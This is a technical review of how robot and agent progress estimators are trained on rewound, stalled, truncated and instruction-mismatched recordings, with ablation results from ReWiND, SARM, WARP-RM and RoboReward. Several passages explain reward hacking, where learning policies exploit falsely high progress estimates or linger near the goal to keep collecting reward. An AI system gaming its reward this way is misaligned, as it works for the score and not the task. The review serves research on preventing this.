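# Training progress estimators on failed, rewound and perturbed trajectories

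## Why estimators trained only on successful runs misjudge failures

A progress estimator is a model that estimates how much of a task a robot or software agent has completed so far, usually as a number from 0 (nothing yet) to 1 (finished). This number can serve as a reward while a policy, the model that chooses the agent's actions, learns by trial and error. It can also show an operator that a robot is stuck, or help separate the good stretches of a recording from the bad ones. The usual alternative in robot learning is to label each attempt a success or failure at the end, which gives the policy very little information about which of several hundred actions helped.

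Most estimators learn from expert demonstrations, which are recordings of a human operator or a script doing the task successfully. These recordings are plentiful and take almost no effort to label. But progress in them only goes up, so a model trained only on them never has to lower its estimate. When a robot drops a cup, the estimate may well keep rising. To address this, researchers have added failures to the training data, some real and some made from successful runs.

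### Inputs, output and labels

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical design. At each moment the estimator receives the task instruction in words, an image from the start of the attempt, a short run of recent frames ending with the current one and, optionally, a picture of the finished task. A vision-language model (trained on images and text) turns these inputs into one number between 0 and 1.

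Recent frames matter because a single image is often ambiguous. If a robot has to pick up and place several objects, the first pick and the second can look nearly identical, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) reports a mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and labelled progress) of 59.5 with only the current image as input. Replacing that image with video of the attempt reduced the error to 36.6, and adding the opening image or the current one to the video reduced it further.

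Training also requires a target number for every frame. The standard target is the normalized-time label, which is t/T for frame t of a successful recording with T frames. In a 200-frame recording, frame 50 gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains its estimator by minimizing the squared gap between its output and t/T, with a second term that pushes the output towards zero when the video does not match the instruction. This labeling method scales to hundreds of thousands of recordings because no human has to annotate progress frame by frame.

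The label is only a proxy for progress, though, because it treats the task as half done halfway through the recording. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that such labels can conflate elapsed time with actual advancement. This problem occurs even in successful runs, because human operators hesitate, misjudge a grasp and try again, as Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. Suppose an operator loses hold of the cup at frame 120 of the 200-frame recording and recovers it at frame 140. The labels still rise from 0.6 to 0.7 over that stretch, so the model is trained to count the fumble as progress.

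### What a model can learn instead of the task

More than one rule will reproduce t/T on a set of demonstrations. A model could estimate progress from which parts of the task the robot has completed, or just from how much time has passed or how much the arm has moved. In expert footage these rules mostly give similar values, so the training loss does little to favor the correct rule, which is the one based on completed parts of the task.

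The best direct evidence for the clock rule comes from policies rather than estimators. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied robot policies that remember the episode so far, on tasks such as picking up a cube a set number of times and then pressing a button. They first checked how well elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions in the demonstrations. It predicted the count correctly 89% of the time on one task and 80% on another, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common count. The demonstrations contained almost no idle stretches, so nothing in training penalized a policy for judging progress by elapsed time.

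Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Success on the cube task fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 trials, and in nearly all the failures the robot pressed the button too early, as if the pauses had counted as work. Rolling the wrist back and forth lowered success as much. When they kept the same pauses out of the policy's memory, success recovered. Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them succeeded in only 21 of 50 trials with pauses, because the pause frames still took up room in its memory.

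This finding is about policies, so it applies to estimators only by analogy. If anything, an estimator is more likely to rely on elapsed time, because its label is elapsed time divided by the length of the recording. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem in ReWiND. Their model needs some information about frame order, for example to tell pulling from pushing, but if every frame carried its position, the model could "cheat" by predicting progress from that position. They therefore mark only the first frame. The memory experiments suggest that this kind of fix may help but not be enough.

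Estimators can also use motion as an easy cue for progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain is still there. A score that follows motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos will rise anyway. In the paper's benchmark, nearly two thirds of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of the runs where the two could differ. This suggests the problem is common, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training only on successes, because some of the evaluators had seen failures in training and others were general-purpose models.

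### Why a learning policy finds the errors

Estimators score not only expert runs but also the rollouts (recorded attempts, successful or not) of policies that are still learning. These rollouts contain missed grasps, collisions, long hesitations and objects on the floor. Such footage is off-distribution, meaning unlike the estimator's training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that an estimator fitted closely to successful runs may score it highly.

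A policy also learns to exploit the estimator's errors, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. No training set covers every situation a robot can get into, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robo-Dopamine*, and an exploring policy will eventually reach a state where the estimate is falsely high. Since the policy learns to repeat whatever earned reward, it returns to that state, so the errors don't average out as random noise would.

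Large robot datasets mostly contain too few failures to prevent this. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports that the people who build them filter failures out because imitation learning needs good behaviour to copy. It also found that three current estimators' scores kept rising during footage of real failures. Putting the failures back does not help if the labels stay the same, because the formula t/T would give the last frame of a failed attempt a label of 1. Successes teach an estimator how good behaviour advances but not how to score a deviation (*Motus2*, 2026), so failures need labels based on something other than elapsed time.

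### From an estimate to a reward

How much damage a wrong estimate does depends on how it becomes a reward. There are two common ways.

A level reward is the progress estimate itself, given at every step. Zhang and colleagues use one and add a bonus for success. Nie and colleagues use a change reward, which is the difference between successive estimates, γ·p_next − p_now, added to the reward for finishing the task. Here p_now and p_next are the estimates before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding an intermediate reward like this is called reward shaping.

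Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot carrying a cup drops it when estimated progress is 0.6. An estimator that tracks elapsed time might then output 0.7, while one that detects the drop might output 0.3.

| What happens | Estimate | Change reward | Level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, estimate rises | 0.6 → 0.7 | +0.093 | 0.7 |
| Drop, estimate falls | 0.6 → 0.3 | −0.303 | 0.3 |
| Stall for one step | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.006 | 0.6 |
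| Hovering for 50 steps | 0.9 throughout | −0.45 in total | 45 in total |

Under the change reward, the clock-following estimator gives the robot a positive reward for dropping the cup when the reward should be negative, so the policy update will make drops more likely. The other estimator gives a penalty of 0.303 for the same action. A stall brings a small penalty of 0.006 per step.

The level reward can instead discourage a robot from finishing the task. It is never negative, and a robot that hovers at 0.9 for 50 steps collects a total of 45 before discounting. If finishing ends the episode, the robot gets more reward by waiting next to the goal, unless the success bonus is large enough. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards changes in progress for this reason. If it gave a reward at every step while the bulb was seated,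 the robot would keep collecting reward for leaving the bulb there until time ran out.

The γ in the change reward matters. Without it, the discounted sum of plain differences p_next − p_now equals a constant plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the levels. This is the level reward scaled down, a hundredfold when γ = 0.99, and it brings back the incentive to stay in a high-progress state. Tan and colleagues tested both forms on three real-robot tasks, and average success was 85.0% with the γ and 41.3% without it. Without it, the robot would reach a state that was good enough and stagnate there.

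With γ included, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode, and the discounted total is minus the first estimate whatever the robot did in between, assuming the estimate is zero once the episode has ended. The shaping therefore cannot change which policy is best, even if the estimates are wrong. But this guarantee doesn't cover how the robot learns that policy. A later penalty offsets the +0.093 reward for dropping the cup, but it falls on some other action. Meanwhile, the drop has been rewarded, which Nie and colleagues argue can slow learning instead of speeding it up. The guarantee also assumes that the reward for finishing is correct. In the Robo-Dopamine system, the estimator declares success once its output reaches 0.95, so a false high estimate can trigger the full reward for finishing.

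Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026), which trains software agents on long tasks, also rewards changes in progress, but its reward is designed to score a failed attempt that got most of the way above one that made no progress. Any passing attempt still outscores any failing one. Under this kind of reward, judging failures correctly becomes part of the objective.

### What the estimate should do

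Estimated progress should fall when the agent loses progress it had already made (a setback), stay flat during a stall, and rise again during a recovery. Wang and colleagues build training targets with this shape. Qin and colleagues similarly want the value to drop as an execution starts to go wrong and rise again once the correction takes effect.

Nie and colleagues draw several distinctions that matter when applying these requirements. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands back on the table, progress has clearly fallen, though it is hard to say how much remains. A gripper that closes on empty air has not suffered a setback, because it wasn't holding anything. Recovery requires the cup to be back in the gripper, so it is not enough for the arm to start moving again. Nie and colleagues add that a failed attempt can keep some of the progress it made, so failure at the end does not by itself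 mean the estimate should have fallen.

Without instruction, people seem to judge a robot's progress roughly by how much of the task it has completed. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 18 crowd workers to rate a robot's progress on a six-part tea-making task from 0 to 100. The ratings rose as the robot completed parts of the task and stayed flat or fell when it was making no progress. At the last step, the average rating was 91.5 for a flawless run, 94.1 for a run in which the robot missed the stirrer and went back for it, 61.3 for one in which it missed the stirrer and carried on stirring without it, and 23.4 for one in which it dropped the cup at the start.

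A separate group, who rated general quality instead of progress, gave the dropped-cup run 91.0 on its final step. Apparently people also give plausible motion high scores when they aren't asked about the task. The study covered only five recordings of one long task, so it supports the three requirements but doesn't establish what number an estimator should output after a given mistake.

### Where negatives come from

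Training examples in which progress is absent, stalls or falls are called negatives, and developers have three ways to get them. The first is to edit successful recordings, for example by playing a stretch backwards (video rewinding), repeating frames, cutting off the ending or pairing the video with the wrong instruction. This takes almost no effort, but it cannot introduce a failure state that was absent from the original footage. The second is to make a robot fail in simulation, where the true position of every object is available. The resulting failures depend on the simulator's physics and its designers' list of things that can go wrong, as Liang and colleagues note. The third is to record real failures, either from human operators or from a policy's own rollouts. These are closest to what the estimator will encounter in use, but collecting them takes up robot time and can damage hardware,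 and someone still has to decide where in the recording progress fell.

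## Reversing video segments to imitate lost progress

Zhang and colleagues introduced video rewinding in ReWiND to avoid needing recorded failures, which someone would have to add separately to every existing dataset. They applied it to five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated tasks and to about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot datasets.

### How a success becomes a rising and falling clip

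The procedure starts with a successful recording with frames o_1 to o_T. It picks a random split frame i and keeps only the frames up to and including it. It then picks a random number k and appends the k frames before the split in reverse order, from o_(i−1) down to o_(i−k). Frames up to the split keep their normalized-time label t/T, and the t-th reversed frame gets the label (i − t)/T.

With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 20, the clip has 80 frames. The labels rise to 0.60 over the first 60 frames, then fall from 0.59 to 0.40 over the last 20. The clip omits frames 61 to 100, so it never shows the finished task.

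The loss adds up the squared errors over both parts. If R is the estimator's output given the frames so far and the instruction z, the loss is:

Σ (t = 1 to i) [R(o_1 … o_t, z) − t/T]² + Σ (t = 1 to k) [R(o_1 … o_i, o_(i−1) … o_(i−t), z) − (i − t)/T]²

The first sum is ordinary training on a successful trajectory that stops early. In the second sum, the input still includes the whole forward part, so the estimator must lower its output even as the video gets longer. The table compares the labels with the output of a rule that adds 0.01 per frame.

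| Position in clip | Frame shown | Label | Clock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 61 | 59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The clock rule fits the unedited recording perfectly, but its squared errors on the reversed frames sum to about 1.15, so training now penalizes it. A rule that adds up how far the arm has moved fails for the same reason.

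Each image has the same label when the video plays backward as when it plays forward, so frame 40 is labeled 0.40 both times. Rewinding therefore gives no new image-label pairs to an estimator that sees only the current image, and it can only help a model that also uses the history. Even that model could fit these clips without learning much about the task, by counting up while the footage looks normal and down while it looks reversed.

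In training, each clip had an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound clips, only the last three frames ran backwards, which Zhang and colleagues included to help with attempts that come close to success. They chose these proportions in small early experiments and did not tune them further.

### Why only the first frame carries a position

ReWiND's estimator converts each image and the instruction into vectors with two pretrained networks. A small transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence to each other, then combines the vectors and estimates progress at every frame. Only the transformer is trained, because a hundred demonstrations are too few to retrain the other two networks safely.

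ReWiND adds a positional embedding, a vector that encodes an item's place in a transformer's input sequence, only to the first frame. If every frame had one, the model could especially easily predict progress from position instead of from the images. ReWiND samples each video down to 16 frames, so the eighth frame of a complete, unedited recording always has a label of about 0.5, whatever the task. Even with a single embedding, some information about position probably remains, since the output at frame t draws on exactly t frames.

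Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with an embedding on every frame. On successful demonstrations of unseen tasks, the rank correlation between estimated progress and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the score for ordering failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They think this version probably overfitted and learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

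The two results are compatible because the demonstration test compares the estimates with elapsed time, so a clock would score a perfect 1. A higher score can mean that the estimator tracks the task better or that it tracks elapsed time better. Video-Language Critic, an earlier model trained to score later frames higher, is a more extreme case. It scored 0.62 on the demonstrations, the best of the earlier models in the comparison, but −0.18 on ordering the rollouts. It differs from ReWiND in many other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate any one cause, but it does show that the demonstration score is a poor guide to how a model handles failures.

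### What happens without rewinding

The rollout test used 17 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World that the estimator had not seen in training. For each task, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch by trial and error and saved videos from different points in its training. They kept two failures, two near-successes and two successes per task, 102 videos in all. They then ranked the three outcome types by the estimator's average reward and compared this ranking with the correct one.

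| Model | Rollout ordering | Reward gap | Unseen demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Without rewinding | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without paraphrased instructions | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Without Open X-Embodiment | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Without target-environment demonstrations | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Embedding on every frame | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The reward gap is the average difference in reward between neighboring outcome types, such as near-success and success. Removing rewinding reduced this gap by about a third and substantially lowered the ordering score. But on demonstrations of the training tasks, the correlation was 1.00 with or without rewinding, so testing only on those demonstrations would not have revealed the difference.

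With three outcome types, swapping two adjacent types in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. If the score is the average over 17 tasks, a drop from 0.82 to 0.56 is equivalent to about nine more tasks with one such swap, and the drop from adding all the embeddings is equivalent to about four. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, so the rewinding result is much more convincing than the embedding result.

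Removing the paraphrased instructions, which have nothing to do with failure, lowered the ordering score almost as much as removing rewinding, so some of the benefit of rewinding may come from having more varied training data in general. Rewinding also seems to need footage of the scene where the robot will work. Without the hundred demonstrations from the target environment, the score fell to 0.18, even though the model still trained on rewound clips from hundreds of thousands of other recordings.

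Rewinding also improved the estimates on successful demonstrations of unseen tasks, even though it is meant to teach the model about failure. The choice of tasks may have helped. Training included opening a window, a door and a faucet and unlocking a door, and the unseen tasks included closing or locking the same things, so the reversed training videos look much like the unseen tasks. The progress labels fall in these videos because the instruction is still to open or unlock, but the model may learn how the direction of motion relates to the words. This is a guess without results for each task.

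A bigger limitation of the ranking test is that it compares whole attempts. A policy early in its training often fails because it never reaches the object, and an estimator can give that video a low average without ever lowering its estimate. So the ablation shows that rewinding helps to tell bad attempts from good ones, but it doesn't directly show that the estimate falls when a robot drops something. Zhang and colleagues plot the estimates over one failed rollout, and the curve reflects partial progress, but this is a single example in which the arm gets stuck near a button it should press, rather than losing progress it had made.

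ReWiND also did not train policies with the versions of its reward model that lacked a component, so its policy gains over other reward models can be attributed only to the full method. Its real-robot test of the reward also used successful demonstrations. On five unseen tasks, the correlation between predicted reward and time was 0.91.

### Which setbacks a reversed clip can show

Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with a robot picking up a cup. If the video reverses just as the gripper closes, the robot appears to grasp the cup and then let go. Reversal works well for motions that the robot could physically undo, because the falling progress label is then about right. For example, an opened drawer slides shut again, a pressed button comes back out as the finger withdraws, and an arm approaching an object moves away from it.

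Reversed video is a weaker imitation of an actual drop. When a video of a robot lifting a cup plays backward, the cup comes down at the speed of the arm, still in the gripper, and stands upright when the gripper opens. A cup that slips falls in a fraction of a second and may roll away. The labels also fall only as fast as they rose. In the 100-frame example, going from 0.6 to 0.3 takes 30 reversed frames, whereas a real drop could erase the same progress in a few.

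Other reversed motions are impossible, so they don't look like real robot failures. A reversed video of a robot pushing a block across a table shows the block following the gripper backwards as though glued to it. In reversed videos of other tasks, letters reappear under the eraser as the robot wipes a whiteboard, or poured water flows back up into the jug.

The more basic limit is that rewinding adds no new states, such as a spill, a collision or a broken object. The failures that Nie and colleagues annotated in simulated kitchen tasks include states that rewinding would miss. In one, a pot falls behind the stove and stays on its side. In another, a mug that belongs in the microwave ends up outside it, upside down. In a third, the robot puts a mug on a plate, but the mug then tips and stays tilted.

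ReWiND's rewound clips also lack recoveries. Their progress labels rise and then fall until the clip ends, and the clips never show a robot picking the cup up again. The estimator may still handle recoveries correctly because it was trained on many ordinary grasps, but the rewound clips don't train it to do so.

Rewinding also assumes that the forward video shows the task going well. If an operator drops the cup halfway through a demonstration and picks it up again, the reversed drop looks like a cup rising from the table into the gripper, and the procedure labels this as decreasing progress. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their demonstrations are successful and of high quality, which works only as long as that assumption is true.

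Rewinding also can't help if the estimator can't estimate progress in the forward video. ReWiND gave poor estimates for a successful demonstration in which two arms picked up a sponge, passed it between them and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reasons are that the Open X-Embodiment recordings contain no two-armed robots, the sponge was partly hidden and the camera was badly placed.

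### Do the impossible clips do any harm?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that random rewinding produces some physically implausible videos. They argue that these should not affect a policy's learning, because a real robot will never produce such a video, so the estimator will never have to score one.

Wang and colleagues, who built the REMORA estimator, point out that reversed footage can be implausible and may not capture how real mistakes and recoveries unfold, so an estimator trained only on successes and reversals misses useful information. In the Event2Reward paper, Nie and colleagues object that reversed footage lacks new failure states.

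These positions are mostly compatible. The footnote is about whether strange clips do harm, while the objections are mainly about what the clips leave out. A video of letters reappearing on a whiteboard may do no harm and still teach the estimator nothing about a whiteboard that falls over. The critics are clearly right about these omissions, which follow from how the clips are made.

The claim that the clips are harmless is harder to judge. It assumes that training on impossible videos doesn't affect the model's estimates for possible ones, but the same network weights produce the estimates for both. If water flowing upwards is the easiest sign that a label should fall, the model may learn to detect that instead of lost progress. It would then miss real setbacks, in which water never flows upwards.

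The ablation gives a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues removed all the rewound clips at once, so the result is the net effect of plausible and implausible ones. On Meta-World that effect was clearly positive, so any harm from the implausible clips was smaller than the benefit of the rest. But Meta-World tasks mostly involve rigid objects such as doors, buttons and handles, many of which move both ways, so the result may not carry over to pouring, wiping or cutting. A direct test would compare random rewinding with rewinding only segments that could physically happen in reverse.

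The critics' experiments also don't settle whether estimators learn more from real mistakes than from reversed successes. Wang and colleagues compared their estimator with SARM, an earlier one that uses rewinding, but they trained both on the same labels built from annotated mistakes, so the comparison provides little evidence on this question. Nie and colleagues still use some edited video. Their model has a second output that classifies progress as rising, steady or falling, and they train this output partly on successful clips with altered timing.

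### Rewinding in SARM and later estimators

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains the second ablation of rewinding and presents an estimator for long tasks such as folding a T-shirt. They kept rewinding and the embedding on the first frame but replaced the t/T labels. With t/T labels, a fully flattened shirt in their data could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the operator had taken to flatten it. So annotators divided each demonstration into stages, and each stage got a fixed share of the progress, equal to its average share of the time. Within a stage, the labels still rise steadily with time.

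The model takes as input the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames taken one second apart. During training, Chen and colleagues appended up to four earlier frames in reverse order. They left out demonstrations with serious mistakes, so the reversed frames were the main source of falling progress in the training data.

To test the estimator, they collected 36 real-robot rollouts for each of two tasks: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. They classified a rollout as a success if its final estimate was above 0.8 and its average estimate over the last third was above 0.6. Otherwise, they used the average estimate over the whole rollout to classify it as a partial success or a failure. The score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36.

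| | Shirt, with rewinding | Shirt, without | Dishes, with rewinding | Dishes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes recognized | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Partial successes recognized | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Failures recognized | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Score | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Squared error on demonstrations | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

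This supports the ReWiND result on real robots and with different labels. Without rewinding, the estimator overestimated progress on failed attempts, while its error on successful demonstrations hardly changed. Across both tasks, rewinding raised the number of recognized failures from 17 to 23 out of 24.

Chen and colleagues conclude that rewinding is essential for estimators that have to evaluate real policies. That seems too strong for a difference of five rollouts on one task and three on the other. In the dish task, the model trained with rewinding also missed two successes that the other model recognized. An estimator that has learned to lower its output may sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. Such errors also matter if the output determines when the robot gets the reward for finishing.

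Better labels may help as much as rewinding. Chen and colleagues also trained a ReWiND model on their data, with rewinding but without stage labels. It scored 0.50 on the shirt task, compared with 0.67 for SARM without rewinding. On the dishes task, ReWiND did better, scoring 0.55 to SARM's 0.50. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their labels.

One of the shirt rollouts shows a kind of failure that rewinding can miss. The robot flattened the shirt and nearly finished folding it, then crumpled it and put it in the corner where a folded shirt should go. ReWiND gave this attempt a high progress score. A reversed demonstration would show the shirt unfolding neatly, but not a crumpled shirt in the right place. SARM tracked the attempt correctly, although it was also trained on reversed frames to predict falling progress. An estimator can therefore sometimes handle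 a failure that was not in its training data, and in this case recognizing the task's stages separately may have helped.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, extended the approach to ten tasks with a single model. They append up to three rewound frames, which they describe as a safeguard against a model that merely predicts the time index. This matters because their main label is the negative of the fraction of the recording remaining, −(T − t)/T, which equals normalized time minus one, t/T − 1. They tested removing several parts of the model, but not rewinding.

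In addition to rewinding demonstrations, they had people annotate about 100 of the policy's own rollouts before using the estimator to improve the policy, because these rollouts contained behavior that the demonstrations did not. In the whiteboard task, for example, the robot sometimes held the stand by its lower bar, so the board tilted and sprang back with every stroke of the eraser. Rewinding the demonstrations could not produce examples of this grip because none of them included it.

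*WEVO* (2026), a system for robots that move around while handling objects, also uses both rewound clips and real failed rollouts. Its estimator takes 16 frames of history as input and trains with up to eight rewound steps. In the failed rollouts, the label rises to the stage the robot reached, then drops to zero where an annotator marked the failure. In a rewound clip of the same task, the label would fall gradually as the clip goes back through states the robot had already passed.

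## Repeating frames, cutting recordings short and changing instructions

Rewinding trains an estimator to lower its output, but an agent can also fail by making no progress, stopping partway or competently doing the wrong task. Developers imitate these failures with other edits to successful recordings, but each edit may leave traces, and a model can learn to detect those traces instead of the failure.

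### Repeating frames to imitate a stall

The simplest way to simulate a stall is to repeat one frame. If frame 60 of a 100-frame recording appears 21 times in a row, its label stays at 0.60, while the clock rule, which adds 0.01 per frame, rises to 0.80. Training on these clips therefore penalizes the clock rule, as training on rewound clips does, but here the estimate should stay constant.

In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present an estimator called WVM. They built it on a world model, a network that learns how scenes change over time, because most vision-language models learn mainly from still images or widely spaced video frames. According to Nie and colleagues, WVM's training sequences combine preserved, repeated and reversed frames, so that progress rises, stays level or falls.

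Repeated frames may be a poor imitation of a real stall because nothing in them changes. During a real stall the gripper trembles, the camera image flickers and the arm often keeps moving, for instance while an operator feels around for a grasp. A model trained on repeated frames could learn that identical images mean no progress, and then treat a real stall as ordinary progress because the images differ. Stalls with movement matter in practice, since rolling the wrist back and forth misled robot policies as much as standing still did in Zhang and An's experiments.

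WVM's results on real hesitations offer a partial check. Wang and colleagues also released Suboptimal-Value-Bench, a set of 800 imperfect recordings from several kinds of robot. People labelled the frames, and the benchmark turns the marked hesitations and retries into reference progress curves. On hesitations, they report root-mean-square errors for WVM of 0.07 on AgileX robots, 0.05 on ARX robots and 0.04 in the RoboSuite simulator.

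These errors are small, but an estimate based only on elapsed time might not do much worse. If a hesitation takes up a tenth of a recording, such an estimate drifts from 0 to 0.1 above the flat reference, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. So WVM may have learned to recognize real stalls, but the scores don't establish it. They also don't isolate the effect of the repeated frames, which would require training the same model without them and comparing the two models on the same hesitations.

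Training on real footage doesn't always solve the problem either. Qin and colleagues trained one version of their model on real retries, inserting drops into the progress labels by hand. On new recordings, that version's estimates often fell too little or in the wrong place.

### Changing the playback speed

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) varies how fast the recording plays instead of freezing a frame. Its estimator receives a window of 32 frames, which are 1.5 seconds apart at normal speed and so cover 46.5 seconds. During training, a sampler draws a speed for each of the 31 gaps between frames. Each speed depends partly on the one before, so playback speeds up and slows down fairly smoothly. The sampler then scales the speeds so that playback covers between 15.5 and 77.5 seconds of footage, or the length of the recording if that is shorter. It also adds one reversal on average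 and starts half of the windows running backwards.

The label for the j-th frame in the window is its signed distance from the first:

y_j = (i_j − i_0) / 1395

Here i_j and i_0 are frame numbers in the original recording, and 1395 is the number of frames in 46.5 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. A window played at normal speed ends with a label of 1, one at half speed ends at 0.5, and one played entirely backwards at normal speed ends at −1. The differences between successive predictions give a speed of progress, which is about 1 at the pace of the training demonstrations, near 0 during a stall and negative during a setback.

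An advantage of this label over t/T is that a long hesitation early in a recording doesn't shift every later label. It also makes a frame's position in the window a poor cue, because the tenth frame can have a positive or a negative label depending on how the sampler played the video. This matters because WARP-RM has a positional embedding on every frame, which made ReWiND worse at ordering rollouts.

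Within the window, though, the label still measures time in the original recording, so an operator's fumbles count as progress. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by training the shirt-folding estimator only on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, all under a minute.

Slow playback also differs from a real stall because the robot still moves towards the goal. A stalled robot can move its arms at full speed and achieve nothing, so a model trained on slowed recordings might learn to judge progress by arm speed.

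Yu and colleagues checked this against real mistakes, which independent annotators had already marked in a set of 452 shirt-folding recordings. In 23 of 24 cases, WARP-RM predicted slower progress during the mistake than during an equally long productive stretch of the same recording. For individual frames, its AUROC was 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen productive frame scores higher than a randomly chosen one from a mistake, so 0.5 would be chance. Arm speed alone reached 0.61, and the change in the shirt's visible area reached 0.68.

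WARP-RM therefore seems to have learned more than arm speed. This is better evidence than WVM's hesitation scores because the comparison includes a simple cue that the model could have relied on. But the comparison covers 24 cases on one task. It also groups all mistakes together, so it doesn't show how well WARP-RM recognizes stalls. Neither study directly compares training on edited stalls with training on real ones. Yu and colleagues advise users to check whether the synthetic signal works on their own task.

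They use the estimates to select training data for policies that imitate demonstrations, keeping only the one-second stretches that end with faster progress than the reference pace. WARP-RM looks at later frames as well as earlier ones, which suits sorting finished recordings better than rewarding a robot while it acts. In a simulated task of putting bottles into a bin, they compared several selection methods that each kept 31.5% of the data:

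| Selection method | Bottles placed per hour |
|---|---|
| WARP-RM | 290 |
| WARP-RM with independently drawn speeds | 269 |
| ReWiND | 231 |
| Random selection | 230 |
| No selection (all data) | 237 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of smooth speed changes, which seem to help. The gap between WARP-RM and ReWiND has many possible causes, including the different labels. Yu and colleagues did not test a version without reversals or one without speed changes, so the relative value of these two edits is unknown.

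### Pairing a video with the wrong instruction

The instruction can be changed without altering the video. Zhang and colleagues do this for the zero-progress term in ReWiND's loss, pairing each instruction with an unrelated video and labeling every frame 0. If the instruction is to open a drawer and the video shows a robot pressing a button, even the final frames, where the button is down, are labeled 0. Without such pairs, a model could ignore the instruction and estimate only how close to finished the video looks.

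To test this, Zhang and colleagues scored every combination of video and instruction for the unseen Meta-World tasks. ReWiND separated the matching pairs from the rest more clearly than the earlier reward models did. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the zero labels contributed.

Randomly mismatched pairs are also fairly easy, because the model can often reject them by noticing that the video shows the wrong object, without checking what the robot did. And a label of zero can be too low. A video of a robot picking up a cup would get 0 for the instruction to put the cup on a shelf, although the robot has completed a necessary first step.

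### How RoboReward makes graded failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use mismatched instructions that deserve partial credit. Their model watches a whole attempt and gives it one score, based on the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
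| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The original recordings come from two sources. Open X-Embodiment provides successful demonstrations, which all start with a score of 5. Lee and colleagues take at most 1,200 recordings from each of its component datasets, because many of these repeat the same scene and task. RoboArena provides real policy rollouts, which human evaluators scored from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues convert those scores to the five-point scale.

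A small language model, Qwen3 4B, first corrects the spelling and grammar of the instructions. GPT-5 mini then receives one frame per second of each successful video, along with the instruction, and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. From this, it plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4. Qwen3 then relabels the video by writing the new instructions one at a time, given the earlier ones so that it doesn't repeat them.

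A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove gets partial credit if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. It gets no credit if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. For scores of 3 and 4, the new instruction must keep the original target object, which makes these examples much harder to reject than random mismatches. The new goal also must not already be true at the start of the video.

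The other edit, which Lee and colleagues call negative clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at several preset fractions of its length. Each clip's score depends on what the robot has achieved by the cut, unlike ReWiND's t/T label, which reflects only when the cut comes.

GPT-5 mini then checks the video frames, instruction and proposed score of each edited example. It rejects the example if the score doesn't fit the rubric, the instruction names the wrong object or the important details aren't visible. If a set of new instructions fails the check, the pipeline generates another set.

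For the test examples only, one human annotator also reviews each example and discards it if the score seems unjustified. The annotator sees GPT-5 mini's reasoning alongside the video, which could make them more inclined to agree with it.

The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples, with no task description shared between the three parts. About 16% of the training examples are RoboArena rollouts. The rest come from successful demonstrations, in which the robot almost never makes a mistake. The failures among them show the robot competently doing a different task from the one in the instruction, or running out of time before it finishes.

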